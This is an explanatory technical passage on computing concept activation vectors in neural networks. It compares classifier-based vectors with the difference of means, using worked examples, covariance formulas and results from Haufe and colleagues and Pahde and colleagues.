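# Concept activation vectors that are robust to distractor features and feature scaling

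## What is a concept activation vector, and how is one usually computed?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents a concept a person can name, such as "striped" or "there is a band-aid in this photo". Researchers use CAVs to find out whether a trained model relies on a concept, and sometimes to stop it from doing so. They usually compute a CAV by fitting a linear classifier to separate examples with the concept from examples without it, then taking the classifier's weights as the vector. These weights also depend on unrelated variation in the data (distractors) and on the scale of each feature, so they can point far from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. A vector computed from average activations avoids both problems, but only under certain conditions.

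Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* so that people could ask about an image classifier in terms of concepts such as stripes or gender, rather than the pixel values and internal numbers it works on, which mean nothing to a person. Saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation at the time, mark the pixels that most affect a single prediction, so users have to inspect pictures one by one and cannot choose which concept to test. With a CAV, the user chooses the concept by supplying examples of it, without retraining the model. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, list later uses that include studying what the chess program AlphaZero has learned and editing smiles into generated faces.

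### Cutting the network in two

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Choosing a layer splits the network $f$ into two parts. The first part, $a$, maps an input $x$ to its activation $a(x)$, a list of $m$ numbers called features. The second part, the head $g$, maps the activation to the output, so $f(x) = g(a(x))$. An image classifier outputs one score per class, and an analyst usually looks at one score at a time, such as the score for "zebra".

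In practice $m$ is large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019), a Cambridge master's dissertation on making CAVs more stable, used the image classifier Inception v3, whose eleven candidate layers have between 81,920 and 352,800 features each. These counts are high because a convolutional layer computes every channel at every position of a grid, and Kim and colleagues flatten the whole grid into one vector. For example, an 8-by-8 grid with 2,048 channels becomes a vector of 131,072 numbers.

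The choice of layer matters because networks tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and things like band-aids closer to the output. Martin's measurements are consistent with this. For each of twelve concepts, he trained classifiers at every candidate layer to separate 50 images of the concept from random images. Accuracy for textures was very high by the fifth layer. For scenes, such as roads, it started much lower and improved gradually with depth. For colours, it rarely exceeded 90 per cent at any layer, possibly because many random photographs also have something green in them. A CAV therefore belongs to one layer, and the same concept has a different vector at each.

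### The vector arithmetic

Suppose a layer has only two features and an input gives the activation (3, 4). A direction is a vector with its length ignored, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction. Dividing either vector by its length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. For (2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) this is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. When one of the two is a unit vector, the dot product is the projection, which is how far the other vector reaches along that direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is about 0.71.

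Covariance measures how two features vary together. If two examples have activations (1, 2) and (3, 6), the feature averages are 2 and 4, and the examples deviate from them by (−1, −2) and (1, 2). The covariance is the average product of the two deviations. Here the product is 2 for both examples, so the covariance is 2. It is positive because the features rise together. If the activations were (1, 6) and (3, 2), one feature would fall as the other rose, and the covariance would be −2. A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of features, with each feature's own variance on the diagonal. The within-class covariance uses deviations from the average of each example's own group (with the concept or without it) instead of the overall average.

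The gradient of an output lists how fast the output changes as each feature increases. If the head multiplies the two features, $g(a) = a_1 a_2$, then the gradient at (3, 4) is (4, 3), so a small increase in the first feature raises the output by four times that increase, and a small increase in the second raises it by three times that increase. The gradient is different at other activations.

### The classifier recipe

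Kim and colleagues start with a set of inputs that contain the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set that is usually random images. Neither set has to come from the model's training data, and some of their experiments used as few as 30 images found with a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer, records the activations $a(x)$, and labels each one $t = +1$ (concept) or $t = -1$ (no concept). The analyst then trains a linear classifier to find a weight vector $h$ and an offset $b$ such that $h \cdot a(x) + b$ is positive for the concept examples and negative for the others. The CAV is $h$, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary (a hyperplane) where this sum is zero and points towards the concept side.

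Several linear models can do the fitting, and each optimises something slightly different. Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers to predict and solves

$$\min_{h,\,b}\ \lVert t - Ah - \mathbf{1}b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2 ,$$

where $A$ has one row of activations per example, $t$ is the list of labels, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the fit penalises large weights. Lasso regression also minimises squared errors but penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. Logistic regression turns $h \cdot a(x) + b$ into a probability that the concept is present and makes the observed labels as likely as possible. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side, and penalises examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Pahde and colleagues, who call any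 vector obtained in one of these ways a filter-CAV, name the SVM as the most common choice. The original software fitted its SVM by stochastic gradient descent, a step-by-step approximation with a random element, and the documentation of Captum, an interpretability library, gives an example built on the same routine.

With 50 images on each side and 131,072 features, infinitely many hyperplanes will separate the training examples perfectly, almost regardless of how the analyst labels them. The weight vector therefore depends on the type of classifier, the strength of the penalty and sometimes the random seed, as well as on the data. Martin got surprisingly different CAVs from the original SVM routine by changing only the seed. Because almost any labeling can be separated, the procedure also always returns a vector, even when the "concept" is a random set of images, as Kim and colleagues warn.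 They guard against this by repeating the procedure many times with new random images and keeping only concepts whose results stay consistent.

The negative examples, which lack the concept, shape the vector as much as the positive ones, and neither a classifier nor an average can correct for a poor choice of them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, appliedAI TransferLab's review of the method, notes that carelessly chosen negative examples can turn a CAV for "male" into one for "human with suit". Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, found in a melanoma classification task that the choice of negative examples can substantially change what a CAV means. Kim and colleagues used this dependence to isolate stripes from other textures, by training the classifier on striped images against dotted and meshed ones.

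### Concept sensitivity

Once the analyst has a CAV, the main thing to do with it is to ask how the output would change if the concept were a little more present. Concept sensitivity answers this with the dot product of the head's gradient and the CAV:

$$S(x) = \nabla g(a(x)) \cdot h .$$

It is the rate at which the output rises when the activation moves a tiny step along $h$. In the example above, where the gradient at (3, 4) is (4, 3), a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) gives a sensitivity of 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. Moving the activation by 0.1 in that direction does raise the output by about 0.48. But a CAV of (0.6, −0.8) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and the analyst would conclude that the concept makes no difference to this input. The network and the input are the same in both cases. Only the vector differs, so an error in its direction goes straight into the answer. (The TCAV score, which Kim and colleagues report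 for a whole class, is the fraction of tested examples with positive sensitivity.)

Martin also tried larger steps. He added growing multiples of the "striped" CAV to the activations of sky photographs and fed the results through the head. The probability of "zebra" climbed steadily towards 1, as one would expect if the vector represented stripes. When he did the same with a "sky" CAV, the network ended up predicting "ear" whatever the starting image, which is hard to interpret as anything about skies. A large enough step may produce activations that no real image would, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether a vector is the right one.

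### Detecting a concept and giving its direction

An analyst may want a CAV to detect whether a concept is present in an activation, or to give the direction in which the activation moves when the concept is added to an input and everything else stays the same. Concept sensitivity needs the direction because it estimates the effect of adding the concept, and so do methods that edit activations or train a model to ignore a concept. But all four classifiers above optimise only detection, with no term in their objectives for how the activations move when the concept appears.

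A direction that separates activations with a concept from those without it can differ from the direction in which adding the concept moves them. For example, suppose a band-aid raises only the first of two features, by 2, while the brightness of the photograph raises both equally. Two photographs without a band-aid, one dark and one bright, have activations (0, 0) and (5, 5). With a band-aid, they have (2, 0) and (7, 5). The first feature alone cannot detect the band-aid, because it is 5 in the bright photograph without one and only 2 in the dark photograph with one. Subtracting the second feature from the first removes the effect of brightness, giving 0 for both photographs without a band-aid and 2 for both with one. An SVM that separates the four points with the widest margin therefore returns the direction (1, −1), but adding a band-aid moves the activation along (1, 0), 45 degrees away.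 The negative weight on the second feature cancels brightness and does not mean that band-aids lower that feature.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also describes the classifier's vector as a detector, because it is perpendicular to the boundary, and the difference between the two groups' averages as the direction along which the network encodes the concept. In the band-aid example, that difference gives the correct direction, (4.5, 2.5) − (2.5, 2.5) = (2, 0).

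Early checks on CAVs could miss the problem because they mostly tested detection. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV. A CAV for "CEO" put pinstripes at the top of a set of striped images, and one for "model women" picked out women from pictures of neckties. These rankings show that a CAV can separate images sensibly, but (1, −1) would also rank the band-aid photographs very well. Martin found that a CAV for "banded" textures sorted zebra pictures remarkably well, yet none of the zebra pictures he tested had a positive sensitivity to it. The network may not use that kind of banding to recognise zebras, or the vector may have been a good detector that pointed the wrong way, and the ranking is consistent with both explanations.

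### Averages before the theory

Researchers were using the difference of means as a CAV before anyone had defended it on these grounds. Martin recommended it in 2019 for its stability, both in his dissertation and in work with his supervisor Adrian Weller. In one test, he left out one striped image at a time from a training set of 34. The SVM's vector changed whenever the missing image was one of the 20 that determine its boundary, while the difference of means barely moved, with a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.999 in most cases. This stability is a good reason to prefer averages when repeatability matters, but a repeatable vector can still point in the wrong direction. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still cites the stability argument when computing its CAVs from averages.

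Researchers working on language models tend to use a different method for each purpose. To read a concept from the activations, they most often train a logistic regression, according to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). To steer a model, which means adding a vector to its activations to change what it does, they most often use the difference of means, according to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026).

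Pahde and colleagues (posted in 2022, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) justified the average-based CAV in terms of direction. They named it the pattern-CAV and derived it by reversing the regression so that the concept label predicts the activation. For a yes-or-no label, the result is the difference of means. They then compared it with the four classifiers, partly on images into which they had inserted the concept, so that they could measure how the activations moved.

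## Why does a classifier's weight vector point away from the concept?

A classifier's weight vector points away from the concept because some of its weights cancel distractors. In the band-aid example, the negative weight cancelled brightness.

Brain researchers ran into this problem before anyone computed a CAV. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many electrodes or scanner locations to tell, for example, whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. Many then read the weights as a map of the brain areas involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* why such maps can be wrong. They warned that a surgeon who relied on one could cut the wrong areas and miss the right ones. Pahde and colleagues built their criticism of classifier-based CAVs on this work.

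### Weight on a channel that has no signal

A simple example has two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest $s$ plus a strong disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, so $x_1 = s + d$. The second records only the disturbance, so $x_2 = d$. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves $s$, so the best linear classifier has weights (1, −1). Someone who took the size of each weight as the strength of the signal in that channel would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both, although the second channel contains none of it.

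Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal from the measurements a filter, and the list of how strongly the signal appears in each channel a pattern. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The backward model, $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$, uses the filter $w$ to estimate the signal from the measurements. The forward model, $x = a s + \varepsilon$, uses the pattern $a$ to describe how the measurements arise from the signal, where $\varepsilon$ is everything else. In a neural network, $x$ is the activation, $s$ is the concept label and $a$ is the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

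A filter has to both pick up the signal and suppress disturbances. If it only had to pick up the signal, the best filter would be the pattern itself. But suppression requires a vector as close to orthogonal to the strongest disturbances as possible. The best filter is therefore a compromise, and it's impossible to tell from a single weight how much of it serves each purpose.

The sign of a weight is no more informative. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the two classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel again has no information about the class. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), which is 63 degrees from the pattern, with the larger weight on the uninformative channel. That weight is positive because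 the disturbances in the two channels tend to have opposite signs, so adding the channels partly cancels them. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 2) keeps the difference between the classes' average scores at 3 but reduces the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42, which raises the correlation between score and class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

Many brain researchers now convert a classifier's weights into a pattern before interpreting them. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does so because classifiers often cancel correlated noise by giving weight to brain sources with no relevant signal.

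### The formula for the filter

Let $\Delta$ be the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ the within-class covariance. With weights $w$, the average scores of the two classes differ by $w \cdot \Delta$, and the scores within a class have variance $w^\top \Sigma_W w$. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic method from the 1930s, is the $w$ that makes the squared gap as large as possible relative to this variance:

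$$\max_w \ \frac{(w \cdot \Delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W w} .$$

Doubling $w$ leaves the ratio unchanged, so it is enough to fix the gap at 1 and minimise the variance. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, $2\Sigma_W w$, must be parallel to the gradient of the gap, which is $\Delta$. This gives

$$w \ \propto\ \Sigma_W^{-1} \Delta .$$

Multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the components of $\Delta$ along directions where activations vary a lot within a class and enlarges those along directions where they vary little.

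Least-squares regression on the concept labels gives the same direction. It uses the overall covariance, which also counts the gap between the classes as variation. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that this covariance differs from $\Sigma_W$ only by a term along $\Delta$. Multiplying that term by any vector gives a multiple of $\Delta$, so if $\Sigma_W w$ is parallel to $\Delta$, the overall covariance times $w$ is too. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, logistic regression also targets this direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. For real activations, that is an approximation. An SVM has no such formula, but the theorems below show that the same factors affect its direction.

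When the within-class covariance is isotropic, meaning that activations vary equally in every direction, multiplying by its inverse changes only the length of $\Delta$. The filter and the difference of means then point the same way, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes. Fel and colleagues state that the two directions coincide only in this case, which is true if they must coincide for every possible concept. For a single concept, it is enough that variation along $\Delta$ is uncorrelated with variation in every direction at right angles to it, or equivalently that $\Delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$. The other directions then cannot help to cancel the noise along $\Delta$.

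The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices, limits how far apart the two vectors can be. If $\kappa$ is the largest within-class variance in any direction divided by the smallest, then

$$\cos(w, \Delta) \ \ge\ \frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa} .$$

For $\kappa = 1$ the angle is zero. For $\kappa = 3$ it is at most 30 degrees, and for $\kappa = 100$ at most 79. It is always below 90 degrees, so this filter cannot point against the difference of means, however strong the distractors. In the Gaussian example of Haufe and colleagues, $\kappa$ is about 20, so the angle can be at most 65 degrees, and it is actually 63.

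Large angles also occur in real networks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* computed a regularised version of the Fisher filter for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. Near the setting that detected the concept best, the filter's cosine similarity to the difference of means was between 0.25 and 0.46, which corresponds to angles of roughly 63 to 76 degrees. Both directions are estimates, and the angle between them doesn't show which is closer to the concept's true direction. In the simulations below, the difference of means matches the true direction, apart from sampling error, because the distractors are independent of the concept.

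### Rotating a distractor around a fixed concept

Pahde and colleagues simulated activations with two features, half of them with the concept and half without. Adding the concept shifts the activation by (1, 0). Every activation also gets independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each feature, plus a distractor, which is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 multiplied by the direction $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$ the distractor changes only the second feature. At 90 degrees it changes only the first, just as the concept does. In between it changes both, so the features are correlated:

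$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta & \sin\theta\cos\theta \\ \sin\theta\cos\theta & \sigma^2 + \cos^2\theta \end{pmatrix} .$$

Their Theorem B.1 compares weight vectors of the form $(1, w_2)$, up to a common length factor. The concept does not move the second feature, so $w_2$ has no effect on the gap between the average scores. It does affect the variance of the scores, which is smallest at

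$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\theta\cos\theta}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\theta} .$$

For a rotation of 45 degrees and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the covariance matrix has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.5 in the other two. The theorem gives $w_2 = -0.5/1 = -0.5$, so the filter is (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees from the concept. With weights of (1, 0), the variance of the scores is 1. With (1, −0.5), it is

$$1 + 2 \times (-0.5) \times 0.5 + (-0.5)^2 \times 1 = 0.75 .$$

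Subtracting half of the second feature removes half of the distractor's contribution. Weights of (1, −1) would remove all of it, but they would also add all of the second feature's own noise, bringing the variance back to 1. Without independent noise, (1, −1) would be the best choice, as in the heartbeat example.

The same formula gives the filter at other rotations, again with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$:

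| Rotation of the distractor | Filter | Angle to the concept | Variance with weights (1, 0) | Variance with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30° | (1, −0.35) | 19° | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 45° | (1, −0.50) | 27° | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 60° | (1, −0.58) | 30° | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 90° | (1, 0) | 0° | 1.50 | 1.50 |

At every rotation, the largest variance in any direction is 1.5 and the smallest is 0.5, so $\kappa$ is always 3. The filter reaches the 30-degree limit at a rotation of 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, it points exactly along the concept, yet it detects the concept less accurately than at any other rotation in the table. The distractor changes only the first feature at this rotation, so the filter cannot use the second to subtract it. An analyst therefore cannot judge a filter's direction by how accurately it detects the concept.

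### Why fitting favours the lower variance

Theorem B.1 is about variance, which neither logistic regression nor an SVM minimises directly, so Pahde and colleagues prove a further result for each classifier. Both results compare two weight vectors that give every example the same expected score but differ in how much the scores vary.

For logistic regression, Theorem B.2 assumes that the scores are Gaussian around their class averages, with the same variance for every example, and that the fit has no penalty on large weights. If two vectors separate the classes equally on average, the one with the lower variance then has the higher expected log-likelihood, because a score below the average lowers the log-likelihood more than a score equally far above it raises it. For example, if every concept example has a score of 1, the logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.31 for each. If half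 of the examples score 0 and the other half 2, the average score is still 1, but the logarithms are −0.69 and −0.13, which average −0.41.

This holds for weight vectors of any length, so in the 45-degree example the expected likelihood peaks along (1, −0.5), not along the concept. More data will not correct the error, because it only brings the fitted vector closer to that wrong direction.

The SVM result (Theorem B.3) is about a hard-margin SVM, which tolerates no example inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. For a given direction, the width of the margin depends on the concept example with the lowest score and the non-concept example with the highest. If $G$ is the gap between the average scores, $\varsigma$ the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and $n$ the number of examples, split equally, then the expected width is

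$$\frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert}\bigl(G - 2\,\varsigma\, m(n)\bigr) ,$$

where $m(n)$ is the expected largest value among $n/2$ draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 0.85 for three draws and 2.25 for fifty, and it grows without limit. As a sample gets larger, its most extreme examples lie further out, and they do so in proportion to the spread. With enough examples, the direction with less spread has the wider expected margin.

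Besides equal expected scores and Gaussian noise, the theorem requires classes that a boundary can separate perfectly, a lower-variance vector at least as long as the other one, and a sufficiently large $n$. The length condition holds in the example, since (1, −0.5) is longer than (1, 0). But the classes are less likely to be separable as $n$ grows, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. With enough examples they will overlap, leaving no margin to maximise. In the 45-degree example, the formula gives a negative width for both directions with only three examples per class.

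The theorem is informative when the concept's effect is large compared with the noise. If the concept shifted the first feature by 6 instead of 1, the expected margin with three examples per class would be 4.3 along the concept and 4.1 along the filter, (1, −0.5), so the correct direction would have the larger margin. With fifty examples per class, the expected margin would be 1.5 along the concept and 1.9 along the filter.

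Theorem B.3 does not cover soft-margin SVMs, which tolerate some errors and are what analysts usually fit, but an argument like the one for logistic regression still applies. A soft-margin SVM's loss is zero for examples beyond the margin and grows in proportion to how far the others fall short, so low scores again increase the loss more than high scores reduce it. The penalty on large weights has the opposite effect, because (1, 0) is the shorter vector. The direction of the weight vector therefore depends on the strength of that penalty.

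### From two features to many

Pahde and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment with 1,024 features, only one of which the concept changed, and added 100 further distractors in randomly chosen dimensions. The rotated distractor still pulled the SVM's vector away from the concept, while the difference of means stayed close to the concept at every rotation. The problem is therefore not limited to two dimensions, where a filter has only one other feature to use. The experiment is weaker evidence about trained networks, because the simulated distractors were independent of the concept by design.

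Haufe and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 64 channels arranged in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. The signal made up 10 per cent of the data, the distractor 60 per cent and random noise 30 per cent. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements, fitted logistic regressions to each, and correlated the weights with the true pattern. The average correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that drives weights to zero, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. When they converted the same weights into patterns (the next section explains how), the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the class label, which is proportional to the difference of means, did equally well.

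All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so consistent across the 100 datasets that they would have differed significantly from zero in a statistical test. A significance test on classifier weights can therefore confirm that a feature helps detect the concept, but not that the concept affects the feature.

The true pattern is unknown in real brain recordings, but an estimated pattern can be checked against physics, because electrical activity from one small source in the brain spreads through the head smoothly and predictably. Haufe and colleagues took a five-minute recording from 59 electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes, and extracted five components with strong alpha waves (a rhythm of about ten cycles per second). They then tried to fit a single source to each component's pattern and to its filter. The patterns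 fitted with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and their sources were in places known to produce such rhythms. The filters reached only 0.27 to 0.56, and their best-fitting sources lay so close to the surface that a less restricted search would have put them in the skull or the skin. The method that produced these filters chose weights to isolate a signal from the rest of the recording, as a classifier does, though it was not itself a classifier.

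### Random samples and penalties

Noise can make a filter miss the concept even without distractors. In another simulation, Pahde and colleagues sampled two clusters centred on (0, 1) and (5, 1), with equal and uncorrelated noise in both features. The within-class covariance is isotropic, so there is no distractor to cancel, and the formula gives the correct direction. But the SVM's vector changed from one random sample to the next, and it strayed further from the correct direction as they increased the noise and the clusters began to overlap. Martin saw the same instability when he left out single images. Pahde and colleagues' test is somewhat harsh because it uses a hard-margin SVM, which has no valid solution once the clusters overlap.

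A penalty on squared weights makes the filter less sensitive to both chance and distractors. In ridge regression, it changes the formula to

$$w_\lambda \ \propto\ (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, measured on the same scale as the variances. This adds $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction, so the ratio $\kappa$ falls, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out. In the 45-degree example with $\lambda = 1$, $\kappa$ falls from 3 to 1.67 and the filter becomes (1, −0.25), which is 14 degrees from the concept instead of 27. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the filter approaches the difference of means.

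The choice of penalty matters most when there are more features than examples, as in the Inception v3 layers with over 100,000 features. There are then many directions in which training examples of the same class do not vary, so $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the ridge filter approaches the part of $\Delta$ in those directions as the penalty vanishes. In this limit, all training examples of a class get the same score, but new examples do not. Logistic regression on separable data instead tends towards the direction with the widest margin.

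Analysts often choose the penalty by testing how well the classifier predicts held-out labels, but the penalty that predicts best won't necessarily give the best direction. Haufe and colleagues chose the penalty this way in the 64-channel simulation, and the best penalised filter still reached only 0.76.

A concept can affect many features even if the filter that detects it has few non-zero weights. If a concept raises a hundred features equally and one of them has almost no noise, the filter needs little more than that one. Conversely, if a concept affects only one feature, the filter may need weights on many others to cancel the noise.

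## How does the pattern-based vector isolate the concept's signal?

The pattern-CAV of Pahde and colleagues isolates the concept's signal with a regression that predicts each feature from the concept label. If the label carries no information about a photograph's brightness, for example, variation in brightness goes into the prediction errors and not into the vector. A classifier instead predicts the label from all the features at once, so it can give weight to a feature just because it cancels noise in another.

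### Predicting each feature from the label

The model is $a(x) \approx t\,h + b$, where $t$ is the concept label and $h$ and $b$ each have one entry per feature. Fitting it means solving

$$\min_{h,\,b}\ \lVert A - t\,h^\top - \mathbf{1}\,b^\top \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $A$ again has one row of activations per example and the squared Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$, adds up the squared errors over all examples and features.

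The errors for feature $j$ depend only on its own slope $h_j$ and offset $b_j$, so the problem splits into $m$ separate straight-line fits. For each one, setting the derivative with respect to $b_j$ to zero gives $b_j = \bar a_j - h_j \bar t$, where the bars mark averages over all examples. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to $h_j$ to zero gives

$$h_j = \frac{\sum_i (a_{ij} - \bar a_j)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_j, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} .$$

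In the band-aid example, the first feature is 0 or 5 without a band-aid and 2 or 7 with one. With labels of −1 and +1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and an offset of 3.5. The second feature is 0 or 5 in both cases, so its slope is 0 and its offset is 2.5. The two slopes give the vector (1, 0), the direction in which a band-aid moves the activation. The predictions are off by 2.5 for both features in every photograph because they use only the label and don't account for brightness.

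The solution contains no covariances between features, so deleting a feature from the data leaves the other entries of the pattern-CAV unchanged. A classifier may need new weights for all the remaining features.

### Why this is the difference of means

Suppose the labels are 1 and 0, and a fraction $p$ of the examples have the concept. The average label is then $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations with and without the concept, so that the overall average is $\bar a = p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-$. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

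$$\mathrm{cov}(a, t) = p\,\mu_+ - p\,\bar a = p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-) .$$

Dividing by the variance of the label leaves $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, the difference of means, whatever the sizes of the two groups.

With labels of +1 and −1, the vector is half as long, because a slope is the change per unit of the label and these labels are two units apart. The regression above therefore gave (1, 0), although the averages differ by (2, 0). Halving the vector halves each concept sensitivity but doesn't change its sign, so the TCAV score stays the same.

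For a yes-or-no concept, the whole computation is:

1. Collect inputs that contain the concept and inputs that do not.
2. Run every input through the network up to the chosen layer and record its activation.
3. Average the activations with the concept, feature by feature, and do the same for the activations without it.
4. Subtract the average without the concept from the average with it.
5. Divide the result by its length, if the sizes of sensitivities to different concepts need to be comparable.

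The pattern-based vector has no penalty to tune and needs no random seed. A program can compute it from two running totals instead of storing the activations, which helps at layers with over 100,000 features.

*FastCAV* (2025) proposes a vector from the average of all examples to the average of the concept examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed that this vector is the difference of means multiplied by the share of examples without the concept. With equal groups, it is half the difference of means. The two vectors always have the same direction, so everything below about the direction of the difference of means also applies to FastCAV.

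### Noise that is independent of the label

Suppose that noise $\varepsilon_j$ with an average of zero, independent of the concept label, enters feature $j$. The covariance of the feature with the label becomes $\mathrm{cov}(a_j, t) + \mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon_j, t)$. In expectation, the second term is

$$E[\varepsilon_j (t - \bar t)] = E[\varepsilon_j]\,E[t - \bar t] = 0 ,$$

so the expected value of $h_j$ does not change.

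Pahde and colleagues prove this for noise in a single feature. The regression treats each feature separately, so the proof also covers noise in all features at once, including the shared noise that turns a filter away from the concept. In the example with a distractor at 45 degrees, the filter was (1, −0.5), but the expected difference of means is (1, 0) whatever the distractor's angle.

The proof makes stronger assumptions than it needs. A distractor drops out in expectation as long as its average is the same in both groups. That average can be nonzero, because the offset $b$ absorbs any constant, and the distractor can vary more in one group than in the other. But if the photographs with band-aids are also brighter on average, brightness enters the vector. A later section covers this problem.

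### Sampling error

The proof describes the average over many possible samples, and an analyst has only one. In a particular sample, the photographs with band-aids may happen to be brighter even if there is no such tendency in general. Schnoor and colleagues derive the size of this error. If the activations have covariance $\Sigma_+$ with the concept and $\Sigma_-$ without it, the difference of means has covariance $\Sigma_+/n_+ + \Sigma_-/n_-$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples. For a feature with standard deviation $s$ in both groups, the variance of the error is

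$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right) .$$

If a distractor feature has a standard deviation of 10 and there are 50 examples on each side, the error in its difference of means has a variance of 100 × 0.04 = 4, so a typical error is about 2. If the concept raises another feature by 1 and doesn't affect the distractor, the difference of means could easily be (1, 2), which is 63 degrees from the concept's direction.

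A filter can do much better in this situation. Suppose the feature that responds to the concept has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the distractor feature. The Fisher filter then divides each entry of the difference of means by the corresponding feature's variance, which turns (1, 2) into (1, 0.02), about one degree from the concept's direction. The difference of means is therefore robust to distractors only if the sample is large enough for the noisiest features. In this example, reducing the typical error to 0.2, or an angle of about 11 degrees, would take 5,000 examples on each side.

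Collecting more negative examples is easy, but it reduces the error only up to a point. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies the case in which the concept examples stay the same and the analyst draws $N$ random ones. The variance of the vector, summed over all features, then falls in proportion to $1/N$. The vector converges, but to a value that still reflects the chance peculiarities of the concept examples. With 50 concept examples and unlimited random images, the typical error in the example above falls only from 2 to 1.4.

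Small errors also add up over many features. With 50 examples on each side, the difference of means is typically off by a fifth of a standard deviation in each feature. If the concept also shifts every feature by a fifth of a standard deviation, the error vector is about as long as the signal. With 131,072 independent features, the error and the signal would be almost at right angles, so the difference of means would point about 45 degrees away from the concept's direction. Features in a real network are correlated, and a concept may shift some of them by much more, so the actual angle can be larger or smaller.

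Martin's stability test left out one image at a time, so it could not reveal an error of this kind. Removing one of $n$ examples moves their average by about $s/n$, while drawing a new set moves it by about $s/\sqrt{n}$, which is nearly six times as much for 34 images. The toy clusters that Pahde and colleagues used to show how unstable an SVM is were also an easy case for the difference of means. Their centres were 5 apart and the noise in the random-seed test had a standard deviation of 1, so with 50 examples per cluster, the difference of means would typically be only about two degrees off.

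Filters also become more stable with more data, but they don't converge on the concept's direction. According to *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), the total variance falls in proportion to $1/N$ for the usual kinds of CAV, including those from logistic regression.

Analysts can also reduce the error by using matched pairs. To find the direction that represents a water background rather than a land background, Fel and colleagues used pictures of 64 birds, each shown once on water and once on land. The difference of means is then the average difference within a pair, and its error depends on how much those differences vary. Because each bird appears on both backgrounds, most of the variation between birds cancels. The four band-aid photographs were also matched, which is why their averages gave exactly (2, 0).

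### Recovering the pattern from a classifier

Haufe and colleagues convert a trained classifier's weights, the filter $w$, into a pattern by multiplying them by the data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This gives the pattern up to its length. They used this conversion in their simulation with 64 channels.

In the 45-degree example, with half of the examples in each group, the gap between the groups adds 0.25 to the first feature's within-class variance of 1. Multiplying the filter by the overall covariance matrix gives

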